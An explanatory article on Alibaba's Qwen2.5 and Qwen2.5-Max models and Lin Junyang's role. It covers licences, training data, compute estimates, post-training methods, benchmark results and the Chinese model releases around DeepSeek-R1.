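# Lin Junyang on Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Max and the Chinese open-model releases of early 2025

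## Lin Junyang, the Qwen team and the release of September 2024

Qwen is a family of large language models, programs that read and write text, developed by the Chinese technology company Alibaba since 2023. On 19 September 2024 Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 generation and let anyone download most of it. In January 2025, days after the rival Chinese company DeepSeek published its model R1, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, which it kept on its own servers. Lin Junyang, who goes by Justin Lin in English, was a technical lead of the Qwen team during both releases and its best-known public voice. His own remarks from those months are few and short, and most of the surviving record consists of a technical paper with dozens of authors, posts under the team's name and Alibaba's corporate announcements.

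Lin studied English literature, took a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University and moved towards natural language processing as a graduate student, according to Dina's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* (2026). In 2019 he joined DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Junyang Lin*, describes an early project called KOBE, which wrote product descriptions for the shopping site Taobao based on a product's attributes and likely audience. Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) dates his appointment as head of the Qwen project to late 2022, when Alibaba merged its language and vision teams into a unit named Tongyi Lab. On his GitHub profile, Lin described himself more modestly as the team's "core maintainer". Insiders told Caixin that the open-source strategy came from Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

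Lin resigned on 4 March 2026 in a one-line post on X. *Qwen AI Head Quits* (Zhang, 2026) links his departure to a plan to split the Qwen team, which had handled every stage of training, into separate groups. The plan would have shrunk Lin's role, and he wanted the stages of training closer together. In August 2026 he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that builds agents (AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks) for the digital and physical worlds. The name refers to pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, a field that a friend had once recommended to him. By November the company had raised money at a valuation of $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

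### How such models work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* gives the example of "tokenization", which Qwen's models split into "token" and "ization". A token typically covers three or four characters of English, or a little under two of Chinese. Developers also measure training data in tokens. Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion, compared with 7 trillion for its predecessor.

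Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so that after "The capital of France is" it gives a high probability to "Paris". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the "B" in a name like Qwen2.5-7B stands for billions of them. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

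Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or instruct model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the model might attempt a sum eight times, and training then favours what it did in the correct attempts. Qwen adds "Instruct" to the names of its assistants, so Qwen2.5-7B is the base model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the assistant. A reasoning model is trained further, mostly through RL, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had introduced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, a week before the Qwen2.5 launch. The Qwen2.5 models of September 2024 were not reasoning models, though the team named o1 as an inspiration for what it would do next.

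A dense model applies all its parameters to every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model routes each token through only a few of its parts, so it needs less computation than its total size suggests. Qwen2-57B-A14B, for example, uses about 14 billion of its 57 billion parameters for each token. Models also differ in who can run them. Users can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, even if its training data stays secret. They can use an API-only model only through the company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw it.

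Developers compare all these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates the model's score and makes it less meaningful.

### From the first Qwen to Qwen2

Alibaba introduced Qwen in April 2023 under its Chinese name, Tongyi Qianwen. The licence for the first downloadable models, Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023), is dated 3 August 2023. That generation came in four sizes, from 1.8B to 72B parameters. The next, Qwen1.5, ranged from 0.5B to 110B and included 14B and 32B models and a small mixture-of-experts model.

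Qwen2 followed in early June 2024 in fewer sizes: 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 72B, with a 57B MoE in place of the 14B and 32B. The earlier models had come under Alibaba's own licence, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) noted that the team released every Qwen2 model except the 72B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Lin announced Qwen2 live on the weekly AI podcast ThursdAI, whose show notes, *Qwen2 beats Llama3*, call him a friend of the programme and a frequent co-host.

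### The line-up of 19 September 2024

Alibaba presented Qwen2.5 at Apsara, its annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. The core of the release was seven dense language models, each in a base and an instruct version. The unsigned Alibaba Cloud post *Qwen2.5-LLM* gives their specifications, including context length, which is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Context length (tokens) | Licence |
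|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 32K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 32K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.09 | 32K | Qwen Research |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.61 | 128K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.7 | 128K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 | 128K | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 128K | Qwen |

Two specialised lines came with them. Roucher's *Qwen 2.5* gives their launch sizes as 1.5B and 7B for Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with a 32B version to follow, and 1.5B, 7B and 72B for Qwen2.5-Math. The 32B Coder came out in November under Apache 2.0. Willison (2024) ran it on a Mac laptop that month and thought it deserved the excitement.

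That makes twelve models at launch, but Alibaba (2024) advertised more than 100. The larger number comes from counting base and instruct versions separately and including vision and audio models and quantised copies, which store each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the 3B model needs about 6 gigabytes, while a quantised copy from Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, takes up 1.9 gigabytes. The Qwen Team wrote in its main launch post that this "might be the largest opensource release in history", but that depends a good deal on how the models are counted.

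Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, which the launch post calls the team's flagship language models, were available only through an API, as was an upgraded Qwen-Max that Alibaba unveiled at the same conference. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025), which the team first posted in December 2024, identifies Plus and Turbo as MoE models. According to a footnote, the paper describes the 1 November 2024 version of Turbo and a version of Plus that had not yet been released. The model offered as "Qwen-Turbo" therefore changed over time, and scores from September and December may come from different models. The downloadable models do not have this problem, because anyone can keep the original files.

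The most visible change in the open range was the addition of three middle sizes, 3B, 14B and 32B. Alibaba Cloud said in its post that users wanted models of 10 to 30 billion parameters for production use, which led to the 14B and 32B, and that the 3B met demand for models that run on phones. The Qwen2.5 Technical Report adds that few other developers offered these sizes. That was fair, since Meta's Llama 3.1, the obvious rival, came in 8B, 70B and 405B, with nothing between a model for a single consumer graphics card and one for a server. The report also says that Qwen2.5 "brings back" all three sizes, but this is true only of the 14B and 32B. Qwen's own list of past models contains no earlier 3B, and the nearest is a 4B in the Qwen1.5 generation.

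### What "open" covered

Five of the seven model sizes are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify, sell and commercially use the models as long as they keep the licence and its notices. The other two have more restrictive licences.

The 3B came under the Qwen Research licence, which excludes commercial use. A group named MadeAgents overlooked this and republished a derivative of the 3B under terms that allowed commercial use. It corrected its licence after the user Nekuromento pointed out the problem in *Model license*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Alibaba Cloud had justified the 3B by demand for mobile applications, yet a company that wanted to sell an app with the 3B inside had to seek separate terms or use the 1.5B instead.

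Alibaba Cloud released the 72B under its *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024). The licence permits commercial use, but anyone whose product has more than 100 million monthly active users must ask Alibaba for a separate licence, as the 2023 agreement also required. Anyone who trains a model with the 72B or its outputs and then distributes the result must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". The Hugging Face user misdelivery quoted this second condition in *Question* and asked how far it reached. It affects many more people than the user threshold, which few companies come near, because small developers routinely use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. The 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math has the same licence, according to the files that Qwen (2024) posted with it.

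The launch posts and the corporate announcement all say "open source". The technical paper more often says "open-weight", which is the accurate term. Users got the parameters, the code to run them and permission to adapt them, but not the training data. The paper describes the data in general terms (better filtering, more mathematics and code, more synthetic text) and does not list the sources, so nobody outside Alibaba could retrain the models from scratch or search the training text for benchmark questions.

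### Lin's words and the team's

The technical paper has 41 named authors, and Daily Paper Cast's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists them all. The names are in alphabetical order by given name, so Lin's position, eighteenth and directly after Zhou Jingren, does not indicate his share of the work. The main launch post is signed only "Qwen Team", and the companion post on the language models is unsigned.

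A statement in any of these texts shows what the team was willing to publish. It may well match what Lin thought, and he may have drafted some of it, but a reader can't tell from the texts. "Lin said" is accurate only for words he spoke or posted under his own name. The paper and the launch posts belong to the Qwen team, and the press material to Alibaba. Credit for the licences calls for the same caution. The AI Engineer biography describes Lin as championing downloadable weights and permissive licensing, which is compatible with Caixin's account of Zhou's role, since Lin could have argued for a policy that someone else decided.

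By that standard, very little of Lin's own commentary on the launch survives. Alibaba's announcement quotes Zhou and Eddie Wu, the chairman and chief executive of Alibaba's cloud business, but does not mention Lin. He appeared live on the podcast that day, and the host's notes, ThursdAI's *Qwen 2.5 new OSS king LLM, MSFT new MoE* (2024), preserve one remark about the 14B and 32B models. "We do not have enough GPUs to train the models," Lin said, referring to the chips used for training. He added that the team had made the effort because many people in the community had asked for these sizes. The notes have an ellipsis in the middle of the quotation, so it is not quite complete.

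The remark agrees with the team's published reason, user demand, and adds the cost of training. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The team had left out the 14B and 32B sizes three months earlier. If these two models were trained on as much text as the 72B, together they required about two-thirds as much computing as it did.

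At the conference on the same day, Wu said that Alibaba Cloud was investing in AI "with unprecedented intensity" and that staying competitive would cost billions or even tens of billions of dollars. His remarks and Lin's may be consistent, because Wu was talking about the infrastructure of a whole cloud company, including what it rents to customers, while Lin was talking about the chips that one research team had for its own training runs.

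## How Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens

The Qwen team credited much of Qwen2.5's improvement to its pretraining data, which grew from 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion. Nearly all public information about that data and the post-training comes from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, which is the team's account rather than Lin's own. The report describes the methods in some detail but omits most of the quantities.

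### Where the extra tokens came from

While preparing Qwen2, the team expanded its dataset from 7 trillion to 12 trillion tokens by relaxing its quality threshold, but Yang, Yang and colleagues wrote in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) that a model trained on the larger set was not significantly better. They suspected that more data does not necessarily help, and they used the smaller set for every dense model except the 0.5B. Given that result, relaxing the threshold again was not a promising way to reach 18 trillion tokens.

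The team used Qwen2-Instruct models, from its previous generation, to score samples of Qwen2.5's training text on several measures of quality, then filtered out the poor ones. Earlier Qwen models had helped to filter Qwen2's data too, but the team thought the newer ones scored quality more finely and worked better across languages.

The team also added the specialised data it had collected for Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. It used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct to write new text about mathematics, code and general knowledge. It then screened this synthetic text with reward models, which are trained to score answers. For example, if a model wrote ten solutions to an algebra problem, a reward model could score each one and the team could keep only the best.

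Finally, the team changed the mixture of text. It used Qwen2-Instruct models to sort the text by domain and concluded that online shopping, social media and entertainment take up too much of the web, often as repetitive or machine-generated pages, while science, technology and academic research take up too little. It therefore used less of the shopping and entertainment text and more of the scientific text. Suppose a crawl contains ten shopping pages for every physics lecture. Keeping one shopping page in five and using each lecture twice would make the two equally common in training. Up-sampling often involves repeating documents in this way, so the 18 trillion tokens may include some repeats, but the paper gives no count of unique tokens.

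The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* also doesn't give the proportions of the final mixture, the share of synthetic text or how much data the filters removed. By contrast, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a mixture of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

Eighteen trillion tokens is an upper limit, and the smaller models may have been trained on fewer. The team wrote "up to" 18 trillion at launch, and Alibaba Cloud wrote "a maximum of 18 trillion tokens". A chart in the technical report shows the full 18 trillion for the 72B model, but the report, unlike the Qwen2 paper, has no table of training tokens for each size.

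Most of the training used passages of 4,096 tokens, which the team lengthened to 32,768 in the final stage. The advertised 128K context of the larger open models depends on two techniques, YARN and Dual Chunk Attention, that quadruple the length of input a model can handle when it is in use. On RULER, a test of long inputs, the largest instruct model, the 72B, scored 88.4 at 128K, while the 7B scored 55.1.

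### Scaling laws for batch size and learning rate

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the results of a larger one. Developers had mostly used such formulas to choose a model's size for a given computing budget. The Qwen team chose its model sizes with users in mind and instead used scaling laws to set the batch size and learning rate. Batch size is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters, and the learning rate controls how large each update is. A learning rate that is too high makes training unstable, while one that is too low slows learning and wastes computing.

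The team trained dense models with 44 million to 14 billion parameters, and MoE models with 44 million to 1 billion active parameters, on between 0.8 billion and 600 billion tokens. From these runs it worked out how the best batch size and learning rate change with the number of parameters and tokens. It then modelled the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The results also helped the team configure MoE models that would perform as well as the dense 14B and 72B.

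The 72B model had five times as many parameters as the largest test model and was trained on 30 times as many tokens as the longest test run. Extrapolating this far is normal. Meta's scaling experiments for Llama 3 went up to 10^22 operations, and the final run used 3,800 times as many. But Meta published its fitted formula and its peak learning rates, and the Qwen team published neither for pretraining, so other developers can copy the approach but must repeat the experiments.

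### Training past the compute-optimal point

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find how a developer should divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. They concluded that the two should grow together, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the tokens. Their 70B model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280B Gopher, which had used the same amount of computing but a quarter of the data. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb.

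The ratio follows from a simple formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. According to the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), α and β are close in experiments, so the best ratio of D to N is nearly constant. If both are 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, the ratio is about 20.

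The standard estimate of training compute, which *UberWeb* (2026) also uses, is 6 operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Qwen2.5-72B, that is 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. The table compares it with Chinchilla, Llama 3.1 405B and a hypothetical model that follows the rule of thumb with the same compute as Qwen.

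| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 18 trillion | 250 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Hypothetical model | 255B | 5.1 trillion | 20 | 7.8 × 10^24 |

Training Qwen2.5-72B took about a fifth of the computing that Llama 3.1 405B did and used more than 12 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb recommends. The rule is only approximate. Meta's experiments pointed to 402B parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its computing budget, or about 41 tokens per parameter, and Qwen2.5-72B was trained at six times that ratio.

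Going so far beyond the rule is worth a slightly higher loss for a model that thousands of other people will run, because the rule minimises the computing used in training and ignores the computing needed to run the model afterwards. The hypothetical 255B model would probably have predicted text a little better. A curve in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), fitted to points estimated from a plot in the Chinchilla paper, implies that training at 250 tokens per parameter raises the loss by about 3.7%. But the 255B model would need about 3.5 times as much computing for every token it generated and, at 16 bits per parameter, 510 gigabytes of memory, compared with 144 for the 72B.

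The Qwen team did not give this reasoning in its paper, but Meta did for its smaller models, which it also trained well past the optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Qwen2.5-7B would be near 2,400 if it was trained on the full 18 trillion tokens. Outsiders cannot calculate the ratio for the API-only Qwen2.5-Plus and Turbo because the team did not publish their parameter counts.

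### Did more data make the models better?

The technical report opens with a chart of three generations of 72B models, trained on 3, 7 and 18 trillion tokens. Scores on four benchmarks rise with each generation, which the team credits in the caption to "scale together with mixture". When Qwen2.5-Coder came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote, "The main innovation here is just using more data" (reposted in Willison, 2024). He was referring to the 5.5 trillion tokens of further training that turned a Qwen2.5 model into a Coder and brought its total to about 23 trillion.

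The best available test is to compare the 72B base models of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. They have the same number of layers and attention heads and nearly the same number of parameters, so most of the difference should come from the data and the training settings. These are some of the team's own scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 84.2 | 86.1 |
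| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 37.4 | 45.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 50.9 | 62.1 |
| TheoremQA | Applying theorems | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| MBPP | Basic Python programming | 76.9 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 64.6 | 59.1 |

Of the 22 scores in the full comparison, 18 rose and four fell. The largest drop was on HumanEval, which the opening chart leaves out. That drop amounts to nine of the benchmark's 164 problems, so it could be partly chance. Still, the team singled out coding as an area of marked improvement, and the 72B base model's coding results are more mixed than that description suggests.

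More data should have helped somewhat. In the loss formula above, with an exponent of 0.35, going from 7 to 18 trillion tokens of similar text shrinks the data term by about 28%. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage because the other two terms do not change. The formula also does not predict scores on particular benchmarks.

There is also good evidence that the quality and mixture of the data mattered. The 12-trillion-token experiment for Qwen2 had added 5 trillion tokens of lower-quality text without a significant gain. Qwen2.5 improved most clearly in mathematics and science, where the team had added specialised data and text from technical domains. Comparing these gains with the smaller one on MMLU is a little misleading, though, because Qwen2 already did well on MMLU and had less room to improve. The share of wrong answers fell by 12% on MMLU and 23% on MATH.

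Meta's results point the same way. The Llama 3 405B base model saw nearly as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B and has more than five times as many parameters, but it scored only 53.8 on MATH. Meta also tested what happens when a model sees the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pretraining. The 8B model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 6.4% on MATH, while the 405B barely changed. A small amount of well-chosen text can therefore move a smaller model's mathematics scores a long way. (Meta left those questions out of the data for its released models.)

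The quantity, quality and mixture of the data all changed between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and the paper has no experiment that separates their effects. Better and more plentiful data very likely drove most of the gains, but how much the number of tokens contributed is an open question. The team could have narrowed it down by training the 7B on 7 trillion tokens of the new mixture and comparing it with Qwen2-7B. That training run would have taken about 4% of the computing used for the 72B.

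### Post-training

The team then fine-tuned the base models on more than 1 million examples of good answers, about twice as many as for Qwen2. It went through the set twice. Much of the work was producing examples that a program could check. For instruction-following, a model wrote both an instruction and code to verify the answer. If the instruction was "reply in under 50 words", for example, the code would count the words. For programming, the team ran automated tests on candidate solutions in nearly 40 languages. To teach the models to write at length, it took long documents from the pretraining data and had a model write requests that those documents would answer. Several automatic systems scored the responses, and the team kept only those that every system scored as flawless.

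The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The fine-tuned model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction-following. The team paired answers that passed its checks, as the better ones, with answers that failed. After human and automated review, about 150,000 pairs remained. The team calls this stage offline RL because it prepares all the pairs in advance.

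The last stage, online RL, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method DeepSeek had introduced. The model writes eight responses to each query, and a reward model scores them. GRPO compares each score with the average of the group. If six responses score 0.2 and two score 0.6, the average is 0.3, and training makes the two better responses more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight receive the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the team prioritised queries whose scores varied most.

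### Labelling criteria and safety tests

In online RL a model learns whatever its reward model scores highly, so the choice of criteria matters a great deal. The Qwen team trained its reward model on pairs of responses that humans and automated systems had labelled according to six criteria:

- Truthfulness: the response is accurate and faithful to the context and instructions.
- Helpfulness: it answers the query, follows instructions precisely and is useful to the user.
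- Conciseness: it is to the point.
- Relevance: every part of it relates to the query and the conversation.
- Harmlessness: it avoids content that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour.
- Debiasing: it is free of bias, including bias about gender, race, nationality and politics.

These criteria can conflict. A precise answer to a request for help with fraud would be helpful and relevant but not harmless. The paper does not explain how labellers should weigh the criteria against each other.

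The paper also doesn't report how often the finished assistants comply with harmful requests. Its closest results are scores for the reward model used to train them. On the safety part of Reward Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, Qwen's scored 92.7, close to the three rival models in the comparison. On a second benchmark, RMB, it picked the more harmless of two responses 73.9% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best rival. The team warned that a reward model's benchmark scores do not reliably predict the quality of the model trained with it.

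The team had published a direct safety test of Qwen2. Yang and colleagues collected prompts in several languages that were likely to get round a model's safeguards, and measured how often the 72B assistant gave a harmful response. The rate was zero for illegal behaviour, about 2.4% for fraud, 2.5% for privacy violations and 22.9% for pornography, in each case equal to or slightly better than GPT-4's. The team may well have run similar tests on Qwen2.5, but the new paper doesn't include any, so anyone who wanted to know whether the new assistants were safer had to test them independently.

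### Undisclosed sources

The most serious objection to the team's account of its data is that it does not list the sources. Outsiders cannot check, for example, whether the team had permission to use the text or how well it removed training text that overlapped heavily with test questions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build and release models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Alibaba, so a zero for Alibaba on an indicator means they found no adequate public disclosure.

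Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* assesses Qwen2.5's successor, Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba earned 3 of the 20 points for data. It got credit for the amount of data and for the sources and purposes of its synthetic text, but none for its public datasets, web crawling, licensed data or mixture of languages and domains. It also scored zero on all five indicators for risks and on the overlap between training data and benchmarks, although the assessors noted that Alibaba had published overlap figures for Qwen2.

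The researchers did not score Qwen2.5, but its paper has the same main gaps. Alibaba was not unusual, since training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. But fuller disclosure is possible, since IBM, which also releases open models, scored 95 out of 100.

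## Qwen2.5-Max and the weeks after DeepSeek-R1

Alibaba released its large model Qwen2.5-Max on 28 January 2025 and disclosed even less about it than it had about the open Qwen2.5 models. The release came eight days after DeepSeek's R1, and much of the press treated it as Alibaba's reply. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had started DeepSeek in July 2023, and people in China's AI community rarely mentioned it before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*.

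### From DeepSeek-V3 to the Lunar New Year

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose MoE model, in late December 2024 and a chat app powered by V3 on 10 January. On 20 January, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Anyone could download R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

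The stock market reacted a week later, on 27 January. Lim (2025) reported in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3% and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value. DeepSeek's models were apparently cheap to build, so investors wondered whether American companies needed to spend so much on chips.

Several other Chinese companies released models in the same weeks:

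| Date | Developer | Release | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek | V3 | Open-weight |
| Mid-January 2025 | MiniMax | MiniMax-01, language and vision models | Open-weight |
| 20 January | DeepSeek | R1 and six smaller models | Open-weight |
| 22 January | ByteDance | Update to its flagship model | ByteDance's own services |
| Week of 20 January | Tencent | Hunyuan3D-2.0, which makes 3D objects | Open-weight |
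| 26–27 January | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-VL, for images and video | Open-weight |
| Late January | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-1M, for very long inputs | Open-weight |
| 27 January | DeepSeek | Janus-Pro-7B, which reads and makes images | Open-weight |
| 28 January | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | API-only |

Willison dates Qwen2.5-VL to 26 January and Lim dates it to the 27th, probably because of time zones. Sources also differ by a day on Qwen2.5-Max, which came out on the evening of the 28th, the eve of the Lunar New Year.

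Qwen2.5-VL was the more important of the two for people who wanted to run a model themselves. It could answer questions about pictures and videos and operate a phone or computer. Lim describes a demonstration in which it opened the Booking.com app and booked a flight from Chongqing to Beijing. It came in 3B, 7B and 72B sizes, and *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek* reports that the 72B beat its competitors on 13 of 21 benchmarks in Alibaba's tests. The licences followed the same pattern as in September, so only the 7B was under Apache 2.0.

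Some analysts told Lim that the cluster of releases was a coordinated response to Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure that President Trump had just presented. Ray Wang of Constellation Research called it "obviously a psyops". The dates don't fit this well, since MiniMax released its models about a week before the Stargate announcement and R1 came out the day before it. The companies more likely wanted to finish before a holiday that shuts most offices for at least a week. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) also rejects the idea that Chinese developers had an agreement, and argues that they made similar choices because they faced similar limits on computing, cost and regulation.

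### What Alibaba disclosed about Qwen2.5-Max

Qwen's launch post contains only a few facts about how the team built Qwen2.5-Max, a large MoE model. The team pretrained it on over 20 trillion tokens, compared with up to 18 trillion for the open models. They then post-trained it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's preferences between answers.

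The post does not give the model's size, which for an MoE model means both the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. DeepSeek had published both figures for R1, 671 billion and 37 billion. Without these figures for Qwen2.5-Max, outsiders cannot work out how much computing it took to train or needs to run. The 20 trillion tokens measure the text used in training, and that was a very large amount by the standards of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3* (2025) mistakenly treated the number as a sign of a small and efficient model.

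The team also did not publish a paper on the model. In the launch post, they ask readers to cite the Qwen2.5 Technical Report, which does not cover this version of Max.

Users could access Qwen2.5-Max through Alibaba Cloud's API or the Qwen Chat website, but they could not download it. It was therefore not an open model, though it came out during the wave of Chinese open releases. Alibaba's press release called it "proprietary", but some admirers missed the distinction. Global Times' *Another Chinese AI model, Alibaba’s Qwen2.5-Max, enters global top 10* (2025) quotes Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, who cited the recognition of DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-Max as a sign of Chinese developers' growing contribution to open source.

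The difference also affects what outsiders can test. Neowin found that Qwen Chat would not answer questions on Chinese political issues. It displayed a message that the user had exceeded a quota, then worked normally when the subject changed. A tester can't easily tell whether the model itself refuses such questions or a filter on the website blocks them. If the model's weights were open, the tester could find out by running it without the website. Alibaba has kept its Max models closed, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a 2026 version as proprietary too.

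### How it scored

The team compared the instruct version with other chat models on five benchmarks. Neowin reported these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-Max | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat requests, scored to approximate human preferences | 89.4 | DeepSeek-V3, 85.5 |
| LiveBench | General abilities, with regularly updated questions | 62.2 | DeepSeek-V3, 60.5 |
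| LiveCodeBench | Programming, with regularly updated problems | 38.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | College-level knowledge | 76.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 60.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65.0 |

Qwen2.5-Max led on two benchmarks and trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three, though only narrowly on LiveCodeBench. It beat DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table except MMLU-Pro, where the team called its result only "competitive" with V3's. These were good results for a chat model at the time, but the margins over V3 were small.

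Later tests roughly confirm Alibaba's scores. LLMBase's *Qwen2.5 Max* lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 76.2 on MMLU-Pro, 58.7 on GPQA and 35.9 on LiveCodeBench. The last two are a little lower than Alibaba's, possibly because the questions or settings differed.

The team also compared base models and found "significant advantages across most benchmarks" over DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and its own Qwen2.5-72B. It left out GPT-4o and Claude because their base models were not available to outsiders. The base version of Qwen2.5-Max wasn't available either, so rivals could not check the team's results.

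R1 was not in the comparison. Leaving it out is defensible, because V3 and Qwen2.5-Max are the same kind of product, and TechRadar's *New DeepSeek AI rival claims to be more powerful* pointed out at the time that Qwen2.5-Max was not a reasoning model. But many readers who saw that Alibaba had overtaken DeepSeek would have thought of R1, the model in the news, which was far ahead in mathematics. Artificial Analysis measured Qwen2.5-Max at 83.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 23.3% on AIME, a harder American school contest. DeepSeek reported 97.3% and nearly 80% for R1. Different organisations ran the tests, but differences in method are unlikely to explain the gap on AIME.

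A week after its launch, Qwen2.5-Max did well on Chatbot Arena, which Alibaba does not run. Users of the site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. In the 4 February update, Qwen2.5-Max entered at seventh place overall, first in mathematics and coding and second in "hard prompts", as Alibaba (2025) announced the next day. Global Times reported that it ranked above DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while R1 tied for third with a version of GPT-4o. This supports Alibaba's claim to have passed V3, at least in the opinion of Arena voters. Alibaba's announcement overstated the model's benchmark results by listing MMLU-Pro among those on which it had "leading scores", since Claude had scored higher there.

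### Alibaba, the Qwen team and Lin on the launch

Alibaba Cloud made the broadest claim in a post on its official WeChat account. Dawn's *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a Reuters story, translates the claim as the model outperforming GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B "almost across the board". Before making this claim, Alibaba Cloud described the model as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The translation replaces that comparison with an ellipsis, but DW's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025) includes it in a longer quotation of the Chinese. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had also claimed to outperform Claude, which the WeChat post did not claim. The post fairly summarized the scores on its narrow set of benchmarks.

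The Qwen team was more generous to its competitor. The team began its launch post by noting that researchers had little experience of scaling extremely large models, and wrote that many critical details had become public only with the release of DeepSeek-V3. Such praise is unusual in a product announcement, and a little awkward here because the team did not publish the corresponding details of its own model.

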